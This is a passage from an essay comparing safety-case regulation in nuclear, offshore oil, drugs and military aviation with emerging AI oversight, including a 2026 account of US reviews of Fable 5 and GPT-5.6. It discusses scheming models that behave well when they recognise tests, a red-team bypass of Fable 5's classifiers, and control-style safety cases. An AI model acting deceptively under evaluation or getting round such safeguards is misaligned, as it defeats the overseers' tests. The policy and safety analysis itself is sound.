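The replacement safety case covers a station with no fuel in it, where the worst credible accident would expose a worker to a modest dose of radiation. ONR would not normally require its approval for a case with such a low hazard. According to ONR's *Hunterston B Power Station Post Defuelling Safety Case* (2025), it did so here because this was the first such case for any of EDF's reactors of this type and EDF had written it to a new standard. One specialist noticed that the standard let EDF set aside severe faults expected less than once in 10,000 years, a cut-off ten times laxer than ONR's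 own expectation. That made no difference at an empty station, so ONR's project inspector recommended approval and passed the point on to colleagues who would encounter the same standard elsewhere. The inspector also warned that the new case would meet only part of a separate licence requirement to review periodically whether the site's safety case still holds.

Over seven years ONR never had to refuse EDF outright. It used its power to get better answers and to keep each permission short.

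### Offshore oil after Piper Alpha

Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after gas leaked and exploded on Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform, on July 6, 1988, killing 167 people. The government had regulated platforms mainly through detailed rules, and its inspectors checked whether operators followed them. One had visited Piper Alpha the month before and found nothing seriously wrong. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, concluded that such visits were too superficial to test whether a platform was safe. He recommended that each operator be required to submit a safety case showing that its platform was safe, and that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) take over regulation from the energy department, which also promoted oil production.

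The regulations that followed in 1992 required a safety case for every existing platform and drilling rig by November 30, 1993. Two years later, it became illegal to run one without an accepted case. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) reports that all 216 cases for existing installations arrived on time. When assessors had a serious doubt, they sent a formal "issue note", in effect a defeater that the operator had to answer. By March 1995 they had sent 13 notes on points that would block acceptance and 575 on points that might block it.

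HSE reviewed operators' answers to its notes on a limited number of cases. About 10% of the notes had led to a real change in equipment or management. The rest had led to a clearer explanation or more information, in roughly equal shares. Most of the regulator's questions therefore improved the safety case rather than the platform, although the physical changes were sometimes large. The operator of one floating platform replaced six mooring lines. Others fitted heat protection on the route to the lifeboats, or brought safety upgrades forward by up to a year. The owner of one drilling rig, which had neither shown that the risks were tolerable nor committed to an upgrade, withdrew its safety case and stopped offering the rig for work in Britain.

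HSE thought the indirect effect might be at least as great, because operators who expect a thorough review are likely to fix problems before submitting. Counts of issue notes don't include those fixes. HSE also complained that some cases for new designs had arrived too late to influence them, because operators had waited until they could supply full detail and by then had settled the design.

### Drug approval and prescribed trials

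People who want governments to license advanced AI most often point to drug regulation and call for "an FDA for AI". The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep a drug off the market, but it asks for the results of trials whose form it largely prescribes, rather than for a safety case.

A company first tests a drug in the laboratory and on animals, then needs the FDA's clearance to try it on people. In Phase 1, the company usually gives the drug to a few dozen volunteers to find a tolerable dose. In Phase 2, it looks for early signs of benefit in at most a few hundred patients. In Phase 3, it compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients, who are normally assigned at random. Since 1962 the law has required substantial evidence of effectiveness from well-controlled studies. The company usually agrees with the FDA beforehand what a Phase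 3 trial will measure and what would count as success. Afterwards the agency's statisticians reanalyse the individual patient data, and its reviewers write their own assessment of whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

The regulator therefore decides in advance what evidence would be enough, whereas the author of a safety case proposes both the evidence and the argument that it is enough. Prescribed trials leave a company less room to pick tests that favor its product, but they depend on the regulator knowing which test to require. Nobody has yet designed a standard trial that would show that an AI model won't sabotage its developer.

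For difficult decisions, the FDA can call on an advisory committee of outside doctors, statisticians and patient or consumer representatives. The agency and the company publish briefing papers, the committee questions both sides in public, anyone may ask to speak, and the members vote. The FDA does not have to follow the vote. In November 2020, one of these committees considered aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug made by Biogen. One of the drug's two large trials had succeeded and the other had failed. Ten of the eleven members voted that the successful trial could not serve as the main evidence that the drug worked, and the eleventh was uncertain. The FDA approved aducanumab the following June because it cleared protein deposits from the brain. Three committee members resigned in protest, and Biogen discontinued the drug in 2024.

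After approving a new drug, the FDA also publishes its reviewers' reports with trade secrets removed. These reports have revealed trials that companies never published. The reports on aducanumab showed that the agency's own statistical reviewer had objected. The FDA kept its rejection letters to companies private for decades and began publishing them only in 2025. Until then, outsiders could check the agency's approvals far more easily than its refusals.

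### Criticism in public before a binding decision

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission considers published expert criticism before it makes a binding decision. Congress requires an independent panel of engineers and scientists, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, to examine applications for new reactors and report to the commissioners. The committee meets largely in public and publishes its conclusions in letters. The Commission's staff reply in writing before the commissioners decide.

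In 2020 the committee was reviewing a small reactor designed by the American company NuScale. The reactor's cooling water contains boron, which slows the chain reaction. After an emergency shutdown, water would boil off and condense, leaving the boron behind. The committee warned that this low-boron water could flow back into the core and restart the reaction. NuScale changed the design so that more boron would mix into the returning water. The committee also raised doubts about the tubes in the steam generator. When the Commission certified the design in January 2023, it left it to whoever applied to build the plant to prove that those tubes were sound.

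The committee cannot block a reactor, so its letters are a form of open review. They carry more weight than the published reviews of AI safety cases have had, because they arrive before the decision and the people who must answer them can block the reactor. But this arrangement depends on political support. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Commission to cut the committee's work to the minimum the law requires.

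### The Nimrod safety case

Approval of a safety case means little if the approving body does not properly examine its argument. On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance plane, Nimrod XV230, caught fire in the air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked onto a very hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

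BAE Systems, which manufactured the Nimrod, had completed a safety case for it with the Ministry of Defence team responsible for the aircraft. The defence technology company QinetiQ had acted as independent adviser. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, to investigate, and he called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) describes how the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft failed. The safety case took four years to prepare, but nobody at the Nimrods' home base helped to write it, and very few people there knew that it existed. The ministry's team signed it off during a slide presentation, with about 40% of the risks still open or poorly controlled, including the one that killed the crew. It also did not address the lack of fire suppression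 in a space where fuel lines ran close to hot pipes.

The Nimrod safety case also started from the wrong assumption. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, quotes Haddon-Cave's finding that the people involved generally thought the aircraft "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s were a warning, but people had got used to them. METR used a milder version of this reasoning from a good track record, alongside other evidence, about Claude Opus 4.6.

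Haddon-Cave found that many military safety cases had similar faults. They were too long and obscure, and they gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Outside consultants wrote them, sometimes without having seen the aircraft. Auditors checked that people had followed the procedure but rarely asked whether the argument was sound.

The ministry had approved the safety of its own aircraft, but that alone does not seem to explain these failures. Haddon-Cave did recommend an independent military airworthiness authority, and the ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including this one, according to his statement *Nimrod Review* (2009). But he also pointed out that Lord Cullen had heard much the same complaints about the railways, where operators did need outside acceptance of their safety cases. Cullen was investigating the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash, which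 killed 31 people. A former railway inspector told him that auditors followed paper trails instead of checking what happened in practice, and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

Haddon-Cave still called safety cases "invaluable". He wanted them to be much shorter and written with help from operators and maintainers. He also proposed renaming them "risk cases", so that authors would try to manage risk instead of assuming safety. Feakins and colleagues report that the ministry considered risk cases and rejected them. Anthropic's risk reports follow an idea similar to Haddon-Cave's.

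### Leveson's objection and the replies

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the method itself is at fault. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe. People who write such an argument tend to look for evidence that supports it and overlook evidence that does not, which psychologists call confirmation bias. A regulator who reads the argument may then start to see the system as the author does. Leveson thinks engineers should look for ways a system could be dangerous and change the design to remove them.

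Peter Wilkinson, who regulated North Sea platforms for HSE for a decade, agreed in *Review of Leveson Paper* that this bias is real but replied that the regulator is there to counter it. He thought Leveson had paid too little attention to the effect of a capable regulator who challenges the case, and had relied too heavily on Nimrod, which he considered a badly flawed version of the safety case system. He also disputed her statement that industries using safety cases, such as offshore oil, had suffered much higher accident rates. He wrote that she gave no source for it and that the published North Sea figures did not support it.

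The argument continued in 2014 on a mailing list for safety engineers. In the thread *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), Peter Ladkin, a professor at Bielefeld University in Germany, asked why confirmation bias did not also cripple American aviation, where manufacturers' own engineers check designs on the government's behalf. His example is weaker now, because that arrangement came under heavy criticism after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. He made a better point in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), where he wrote that some companies present the same arguments for the same equipment to aviation authorities and to safety-case regulators, and that he saw no systematic difference in how the assessors approached them. In the same thread, Tracy White, who had written several safety cases, accepted that an author starts out intending to argue that the system is safe, but insisted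 that the author can claim only what the evidence supports.

White's reply shows that honest authors can resist confirmation bias, but not that they usually do. Chris Hobbs's *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (2015) reports research suggesting that a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to produce. Modern methods try to build in challenges to the argument, such as the search for defeaters and the counter-cases that Barrett's team used against DeepMind's argument. These do make a reviewer do what Leveson asks.

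So the outcome depends mostly on the reviewer. In her own post to the earlier thread, Leveson complained that her critics were ignoring a practical problem. She argued that the United States would struggle to find regulators able to evaluate whatever argument they were given, and would not pay for enough of them. Wilkinson partly agreed, noting that British and Australian offshore regulators had better pay and status than their American counterparts, at least in the past. His defence of safety cases therefore holds only for countries willing to fund the regulator well.

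### Do safety cases prevent accidents?

Nobody has shown convincingly that safety cases improve safety. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) made the most direct attempt in its 1995 evaluation. It added up the deaths that operators expected each year on 13 offshore installations whose safety cases contained enough figures. The total fell from 4 before the planned safety work to 1.19 after it. These were the operators' own estimates, and some operators had yet to carry out the work. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the improvement. HSE said that other influences had probably contributed, including the industry's own response to the Piper Alpha disaster.

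Its survey of managers supports this. Nine of the 21 companies said that the regulations had directly shaped how they managed safety, while most of the others credited Cullen's report. Among 1,102 offshore workers, 72% felt more confident because every installation would need an accepted safety case, but more than one in five thought that HSE wrote the safety cases. HSE estimated that the industry spent between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion on compliance up to the end of 1995.

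Later evidence is similar. Wilkinson cites a 2003 study in which the consultancy Vectra found good support for the view that the regulations had improved how companies identified and controlled hazards. Some companies thought through their operations systematically for the first time when they wrote a safety case. HSE later concluded that people still considered the regime the most effective way to regulate offshore installations, but its review was deliberately light and relied largely on surveys and workshops.

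Accident records can't show whether safety cases prevent disasters on the scale of Piper Alpha, because such disasters are so rare. Britain has had no comparable platform disaster since safety cases became compulsory in 1995. But if, for illustration, one would happen every 25 years on average without safety cases, there would still be a nearly three in ten chance of going 31 years without one. Minor injuries are more common, but they are a poor guide because a company that is good at preventing falls may still be bad at preventing explosions.

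In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work in the field, say the evidence for the value of safety cases is poor. Companies rarely publish their safety cases or share data, and no company will build the same system twice to compare methods. They add that a safety case is unlikely to have no effect, because even a useless one does harm by taking money from other safety work. *Probative Blindness* describes how safety work can make an organisation more confident without teaching it anything about its real problems, even when skilled people do the work with enthusiasm.

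Habli and colleagues conclude that researchers should ask whether, and in which settings, safety cases work better than alternatives such as detailed engineering standards. On current evidence, a well-funded regulator that challenges safety cases probably makes operators think harder about their hazards, but it is unknown how many lives this saves.

### Whether the method transfers to AI

This weak record matters for AI because advocates of safety cases for frontier models usually point to their use in dangerous industries. Feakins, Habli and colleagues argue that this justification fails unless AI developers also adopt those industries' methods. They found that the AI literature had borrowed the term and some of the diagrams, but little of the systematic work on hazards that comes before a safety case.

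That work is harder for AI. Everyone at Hunterston agreed on what the graphite core had to do: let the control rods and fuel move, direct the cooling gas and help sustain a stable reaction. Each crack mattered only so far as it threatened one of those functions. No such list exists for a general-purpose model. Feakins and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned a goal slightly different from the intended one. They ask whether this becomes a hazardous event only when it could cause billions of dollars of damage, only when deaths are foreseeable, or only when the model is deliberately scheming, and who should decide. A regulator would have to settle this before it could judge any safety case. Frontier AI also has few established standards of the kind that operators in other industries work to.

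Feakins and colleagues think developers can close part of this gap by keeping a log of known hazards, recording what they did about each one during training and before release, and stating openly which risks remain. They are less hopeful about quantifying the risks, since many engineering methods for doing so would work poorly on systems as unpredictable as large AI models. The usual formula, probability times severity, also breaks down if the worst outcome is human extinction, because the severity appears infinite. They suggest falling back on the British rule that an operator must reduce a risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. That rule offers little help here, since no cost is disproportionate to an infinite harm.

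The second difficulty is speed. Graphite degrades gradually, EDF could inspect it, and a second reactor of the same design provided extra data. But EDF's predictions still failed in 2018, and getting approval for a new safety case that covered six months then took more than two years. DeepMind's scheming case was meant to last only about four months, and a model's abilities can grow after release with better prompts and tools. The most useful thing to copy from Hunterston may be the form of the permission, which lapsed after a measured amount of use and came with a requirement to inspect again. Even without a complete theory of the hazards, an AI regulator could tie a permission to a set amount of further training or a fixed list of tools.

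The hardest part to transfer to AI is the assumption that the system doesn't react to the people testing it. Whether a reactor brick is cracked doesn't depend on whether anyone is inspecting it, and the timing of an earthquake doesn't depend on whether the control rods are stuck. A scheming model, however, might behave well whenever it recognised a test and wait to cause harm until safeguards had failed. Engineers who estimate a failure rate from trials assume that the trials resemble normal use, and a scheming model would have an incentive to make the two differ.

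Feakins and colleagues are wary of mixing safety, which concerns accidents, with security, which concerns attackers. They note that engineers have traditionally handled the two separately, and that safety specialists would be surprised by a proposal for a "national security safety case". But critics' best argument against borrowing from the nuclear and oil industries also rests on this separation. If the danger is a model that works against its overseers, the accident record of oil platforms is the wrong precedent, and developers should look to fields where people expect an intelligent opponent, such as cryptography.

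Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute have sketched a safety case that assumes the model may be hostile and has a team of people play its part and try to defeat the safeguards. A METR researcher did something similar inside Anthropic. Such a result does not depend on the model having behaved honestly in tests, but it does depend on the human team being at least as good at the attack as the model. Feakins and colleagues favour safer choices during training, which should help against both accidents and scheming. But a regulator would still need to check that the training had worked, and a scheming model may recognise that it is being tested.

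## The United States government's pre-release review of AI models in 2026

No American agency has the powers over AI that Britain's nuclear regulator used at Hunterston. But in June 2026, one company withdrew a model already in public use because of a government order, and another held a model back at the government's request. Both models went on general release only after federal experts had tested them. The administration describes its reviews as voluntary. It asks developers for access to a model rather than a safety case, and keeps the terms of the review confidential.

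### From testing agreements to an executive order

The government had been testing unreleased models for some time through a small centre in the Commerce Department, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The centre began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and was called CAISI from June 2025 until autumn 2026. It tests models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, but cannot stop a release. By early May 2026 it had completed more than 40 assessments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. That month Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give it access to their models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements.

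By May 2026 some officials wanted more than testing agreements. In April Anthropic had revealed that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding weaknesses in computer networks, and had given it only to a limited group of organisations. On May 6 Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, told Fox Business that the White House was studying an order for such models. Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order* (2026) reported that companies would release them after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". The comparison implied that developers would have to prove their models safe and that the government could refuse to allow their release. Other officials wanted the government to see new models first but not to block them, according to a New York Times report cited in Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

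The order that President Trump signed on June 2 followed the second idea, at least on paper. In late May, the White House had invited AI executives to watch him sign a nearly identical draft, then abruptly postponed the event (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before other organisations received it, though some in the industry had pushed for 14. The signed order allows up to 30 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

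The order appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to set up a review with these steps:

1. Agencies develop a classified set of tests of what AI models can do in cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
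2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on is covered.
3. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who use the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure such as banks and utilities.

The order places the 30 days before the limited release to partners, so the public could wait longer than 30 days. News reports often describe the period as a wait before public release. The threshold depends only on cyber capabilities. It does not cover biological weapons or sabotage by the model itself, which take up much of Anthropic's risk reports.

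A further clause provides that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance for releasing AI models. This prevents agencies from using the order as a source of licensing power, but another clause preserves their existing authority under other laws. A White House official therefore overstated the restriction in later describing it as a bar on mandatory licensing. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of the other laws that agencies can still use.

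### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model on June 9. Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of organisations for defensive security work. Fable 5 went to the public with much stronger safeguards. The most important were classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block anything that looks like help with a cyberattack. Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, such as some ordinary searches for bugs, so that a user who slipped slightly past the classifiers would probably still reach only harmless material. Before the launch, Anthropic's staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers together spent thousands of hours attacking these safeguards.

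At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that immediately barred it from giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model without a licence. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter contained no specific details of the security concern.

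The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the bypass made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model. Anthropic called the finding narrow and minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model tested, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic ran those tests itself and had an interest in the result, but *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*, an article in the trade publication CyberScoop, also described the abilities in Amazon's report as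 well short of the cutting edge.

Amazon had found a possible objection to Anthropic's claim that Fable 5 was safe for the public. Its report refuted the claim if "safe" meant that Fable 5's safeguards block every request for help in exploiting a flaw, but did little to weaken it if "safe" meant that Fable 5 gives the public no dangerous ability that other public models lack. Britain's nuclear regulator had a written safety case and could ask which step a new finding affected. Commerce and Anthropic had no agreed written case, so they argued over how alarming the finding was.

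#### The legal basis

The Commerce Department relied on export control law, which governs what American companies may send abroad. Its Bureau of Industry and Security can send a company an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that the company now needs a licence for a particular transaction. The letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation a new rule would need. The bureau had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

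Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Most of the legal doubt is about whether letting someone chat with a model counts as sharing it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out the case that it does not. A user receives answers but never sees the model's weights or code. The bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, and has said that technology is not released just because someone could access it. The best reply available to Commerce is that foreign laboratories can copy some of a model's abilities by training their own model on a huge number of its answers, which is called distillation. The essay counters that the same rules exempt finished software, even though a determined engineer can take it apart and recover much of the original.

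The regulation that Commerce cited is also narrower than the letter. It covers military intelligence uses by a set of countries that includes Russia and China, but the letter applied to every foreign national, including Canadians and Britons. Commerce also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, found the authority more plausible because some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they contained information needed to build cyberweapons. A ban on all foreign access would then depend on whether Anthropic's safeguards reliably blocked such answers, which was the point in dispute. He also noted that in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill extending export controls to remote access, apparently because it thought existing law did not cover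 it. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the directive on June 23.

#### How the controls ended

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. CAISSI tested the old and new safeguards, and according to Anthropic, CAISSI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. On June 26, Commerce let named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain*. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the letter.

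The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, assign staff to work alongside federal testers, and set aside computing power for government research. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

Anthropic did not object to the government having such a power. In its June 12 statement it supported letting the government block unsafe releases, through a process set by statute that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts, and it argued that the letter met none of those conditions. It then began drafting a scale for judging bypasses with Microsoft, Google and Amazon, whose report had started the dispute. The scale has four parts:

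- how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much work it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

Judging by Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would score low on the first part. If both sides had accepted a scale beforehand, they would at least have had something specific to disagree about.

### The delay of GPT-5.6

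OpenAI received a request rather than a legal order. It had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month and thought it might have to release the model in stages, but it did not expect the government to approve individual customers. On June 26, the day Commerce partly relaxed its controls on Mythos 5, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to only around 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI described the arrangement more mildly in its announcement, writing that it had shared the participants' names with the government.

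OpenAI complied, but wrote that this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and the people who defend computer systems. It thought complying was the fastest way to a wide release while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. The government had also just taken a rival's model off the market, so OpenAI had reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion.

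CAISSI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer its questions. On July 7 OpenAI announced that it would release the model publicly on July 9. A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light, but a White House official disputed the phrase. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said in Axios' July *Scoop* (2026), adding that the timing and scope of releases were entirely up to the companies.

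### Permission without published conditions

Lutnick's word "approve" and the White House's denial are hard to reconcile, though both can be true in a narrow sense. No law required OpenAI to get permission, but Commerce did have to lift a legal control on Anthropic. In practice, neither company could sell its model widely until officials were satisfied.

Dean Ball, who had proposed with Daniel Kokotajlo in 2024 that developers publish their safety cases without needing approval, criticized the system in late June. In *What Should Be Done*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he described it as de facto licensing in which "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed". He thought that even the administration did not know what would make it comfortable with a public release, and so would keep refusing until someone wrote a standard.

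Ball works at OpenAI, whose model was under restriction when he wrote the post, but he said it was not an official or unofficial view of the company. He had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, and he agreed with the administration that the risks were serious and that the government had to act. His prediction was too pessimistic, since Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 both reached the public within about two weeks without any published standard. But the next developer could not learn from either release what it would have to show.

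Officials have been open about the pressure behind the voluntary process. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the letter to Anthropic because letters of this kind did not require it. He said the government had assessed the risk itself and that this work belonged to CAISSI. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next company come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June order, as S&P Global (2026) reported. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that private letters to single companies were replacing open rules that apply to everyone.

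Under ordinary regulatory approval, the developer must apply, the authority must decide, and the law sets out who may do what. In the American version, a developer applies because it fears an export control letter. It can't look up the grounds for refusal in advance, and the government may act against some companies and not others. Rozenshtein reported that the government had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. The Pentagon had been in a public fight with Anthropic since March, when it labelled the company a supply chain risk after Anthropic refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June controls. This doesn't prove that politics caused the letter, and OpenAI's treatment two weeks later suggests that officials were worried about more than one company. But outsiders can't rule out a political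 motive without published criteria.

### The confidential framework

The administration met the June order's August 1 deadline for finishing its framework for voluntary review. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had seen a draft, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, and companies had proposed changes. On August 4, officials went through the final version with selected companies at the White House. Attendees could not scan or photograph it, so they are working largely from memory, according to Axios' September *Scoop* (2026). The White House decided not to publish the framework and had not done so by September 10, CBS News reported.

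| Part of the review | What the public can see |
|---|---|
| The executive order, including the 30-day limit | Everything |
| The cyber tests and the threshold for a covered model | Nothing, because they are classified |
| The framework that developers follow | Only what attendees have told reporters, although it is unclassified |
| The government's findings about a model | Nothing, unless the government or the developer chooses to reveal them |
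| Which developers have taken part, and with which models | Whatever the developer or the government chooses to reveal |

According to those accounts, a covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses a national security risk. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) quotes a person familiar with the briefing who said that the framework defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk". A developer can ask the government whether a borderline model is covered, but has no published test to check the answer against.

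The framework exempts open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies at the August meeting they were considering including these models. Several of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba, which have little reason to join a voluntary scheme. The scheme works on companies that want to stay in the American government's "good graces", as a source put it in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). An export control letter would not help either, since a Chinese company does not need an American licence to publish its own model.

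The framework also has no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents caused by unreleased models, such as OpenAI's involvement in the July breach of Hugging Face.

The government has not disclosed how many models it has reviewed under the framework, how long the reviews took or whether it refused or changed any. CAISSI's total of more than 40 assessments dates from May, before the order. Outsiders can therefore follow only two reviews in any detail, both from June, before the framework existed. Those reviews delayed general access by 19 and 13 days, and the developer changed its safeguards during one of them. By contrast, a doctor who disagrees with a drug approval can read the agency's reasoning in the FDA's published reviews.

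### The argument over secrecy

On September 8, more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. The Center for Democracy and Technology, which campaigns for digital rights, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, led the effort. The letter's supporters argue that secret rules favour large companies, as Stan (2026) explains in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. The biggest developers commented on a draft and heard the final terms in person, while officials generally left out smaller and open-source companies.

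The immediate harm to small companies looks limited, because the framework covers only the most advanced closed models, which few small companies build. But smaller laboratories told Fortune they worry that customers might come to prefer closed models with a government stamp. A company that grows into the covered category would also start without knowledge that its rivals have had since August. Some companies outside the briefing may not volunteer because they know too little about what they would be agreeing to, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*.

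Both supporters and critics of regulation object to the secrecy. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary than anything under President Biden. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) argued that an evaluation is supposed to reassure people that a model is safe, but can't if outsiders don't know what the government tested or found.

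There are serious reasons to keep some of this secret. A detailed account of how the NSA measures a model's hacking ability could help attackers, and might show other governments which abilities the United States considers most useful. A developer that knew the exact threshold could also train a model to score just below it. A Semafor columnist defended the secrecy on different grounds, arguing that AI safety testing was too immature for there to be much worth hiding, though he accepted that nobody would tolerate secret tests for drugs or cars. He thought that nobody could yet certify a model as safe, and that the real use of the review was to give the government a head start on coming developments, including abilities it may want for its own operations.

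The first argument justifies classifying the tests and the threshold. It does not explain why the White House also withholds the rest of the framework, which it chose not to classify. An attacker would learn very little from the steps of a review, the deadlines, the definition of a covered model or the way to appeal a decision. The columnist's argument could also support publication, because immature methods benefit most from criticism. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISSI's parent body, ran its cipher contests in the open before anyone knew which designs would survive. If the review mainly gives officials early knowledge of a model's abilities, as the columnist suggests, the public should not take a release that follows it as a sign that the government found the model safe.

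### CAISSI's changing position and the September accord

CAISI, the centre that does the testing, has had an unsettled year. Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, became its director in April, after moving across the country and giving up Anthropic shares to take the job. The administration removed him after four days, reportedly because White House officials were uneasy about his ties to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology has been acting director since. Ball wrote in June that CAISI's staff had reportedly spent much of the crisis over Mythos under a stop-work order and could not even talk to other agencies.

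CAISSI has also stopped publishing its evaluations. In August members of Congress began asking why it no longer released reports on the safety of particular AI systems. In November two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISSI to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, 2026). The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

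Critics of the change fear that political staff could alter or bury findings that embarrass the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring CAISSI more influence and perhaps a larger budget. A published report would give some protection against interference, because outsiders could compare it with their own tests and the developer's claims, making a softened finding easier to notice. The US nuclear regulator's expert committee has this protection, because its letters are public before the commissioners decide.

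In autumn the administration turned towards having companies check themselves. On September 29 Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord on AI safety. It consists mainly of voluntary measures, including assessments by internal and external auditors, but leaves room for later regulation (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). The companies have until December 31 to hire their outside auditors. Trump called for "tremendous self-policing". By early November his administration had not said how it would monitor whether the companies kept their promises.

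The accord makes it less clear what CAISSI is for. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a technology and civil rights non-profit, asked the Associated Press what role government testing would play if the largest companies were also setting up their own evaluations and hiring outside firms. An outside firm may get better access than the government, as METR now has at Anthropic, but the company can limit that access or end the arrangement. CAISSI's tests come with the threat of an export control letter. Bills now before Congress would replace that threat with duties written into law, but lawmakers have not agreed on which duties.

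## Laws and bills that combine disclosure, outside checks and a power to block

Three American states and the European Union now have laws on the safety of frontier AI models. These laws mainly require disclosure to the public or a regulator, and none requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. Newer proposals, most written after the hacking incidents of summer 2026, would add private auditors, government testers and an official who can stop a model.

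The laws and bills differ in who writes the argument that a model is safe, who checks it, how much the public sees, who can block the model, and when the rules start to apply. Most require something close to a safety case under another name, such as a safety framework or a report on each new model.

### State laws that rely on disclosure

When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he asked a group of researchers what California should do instead. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended that the state "trust but verify". SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, turned that idea into law and has applied since January 2026.

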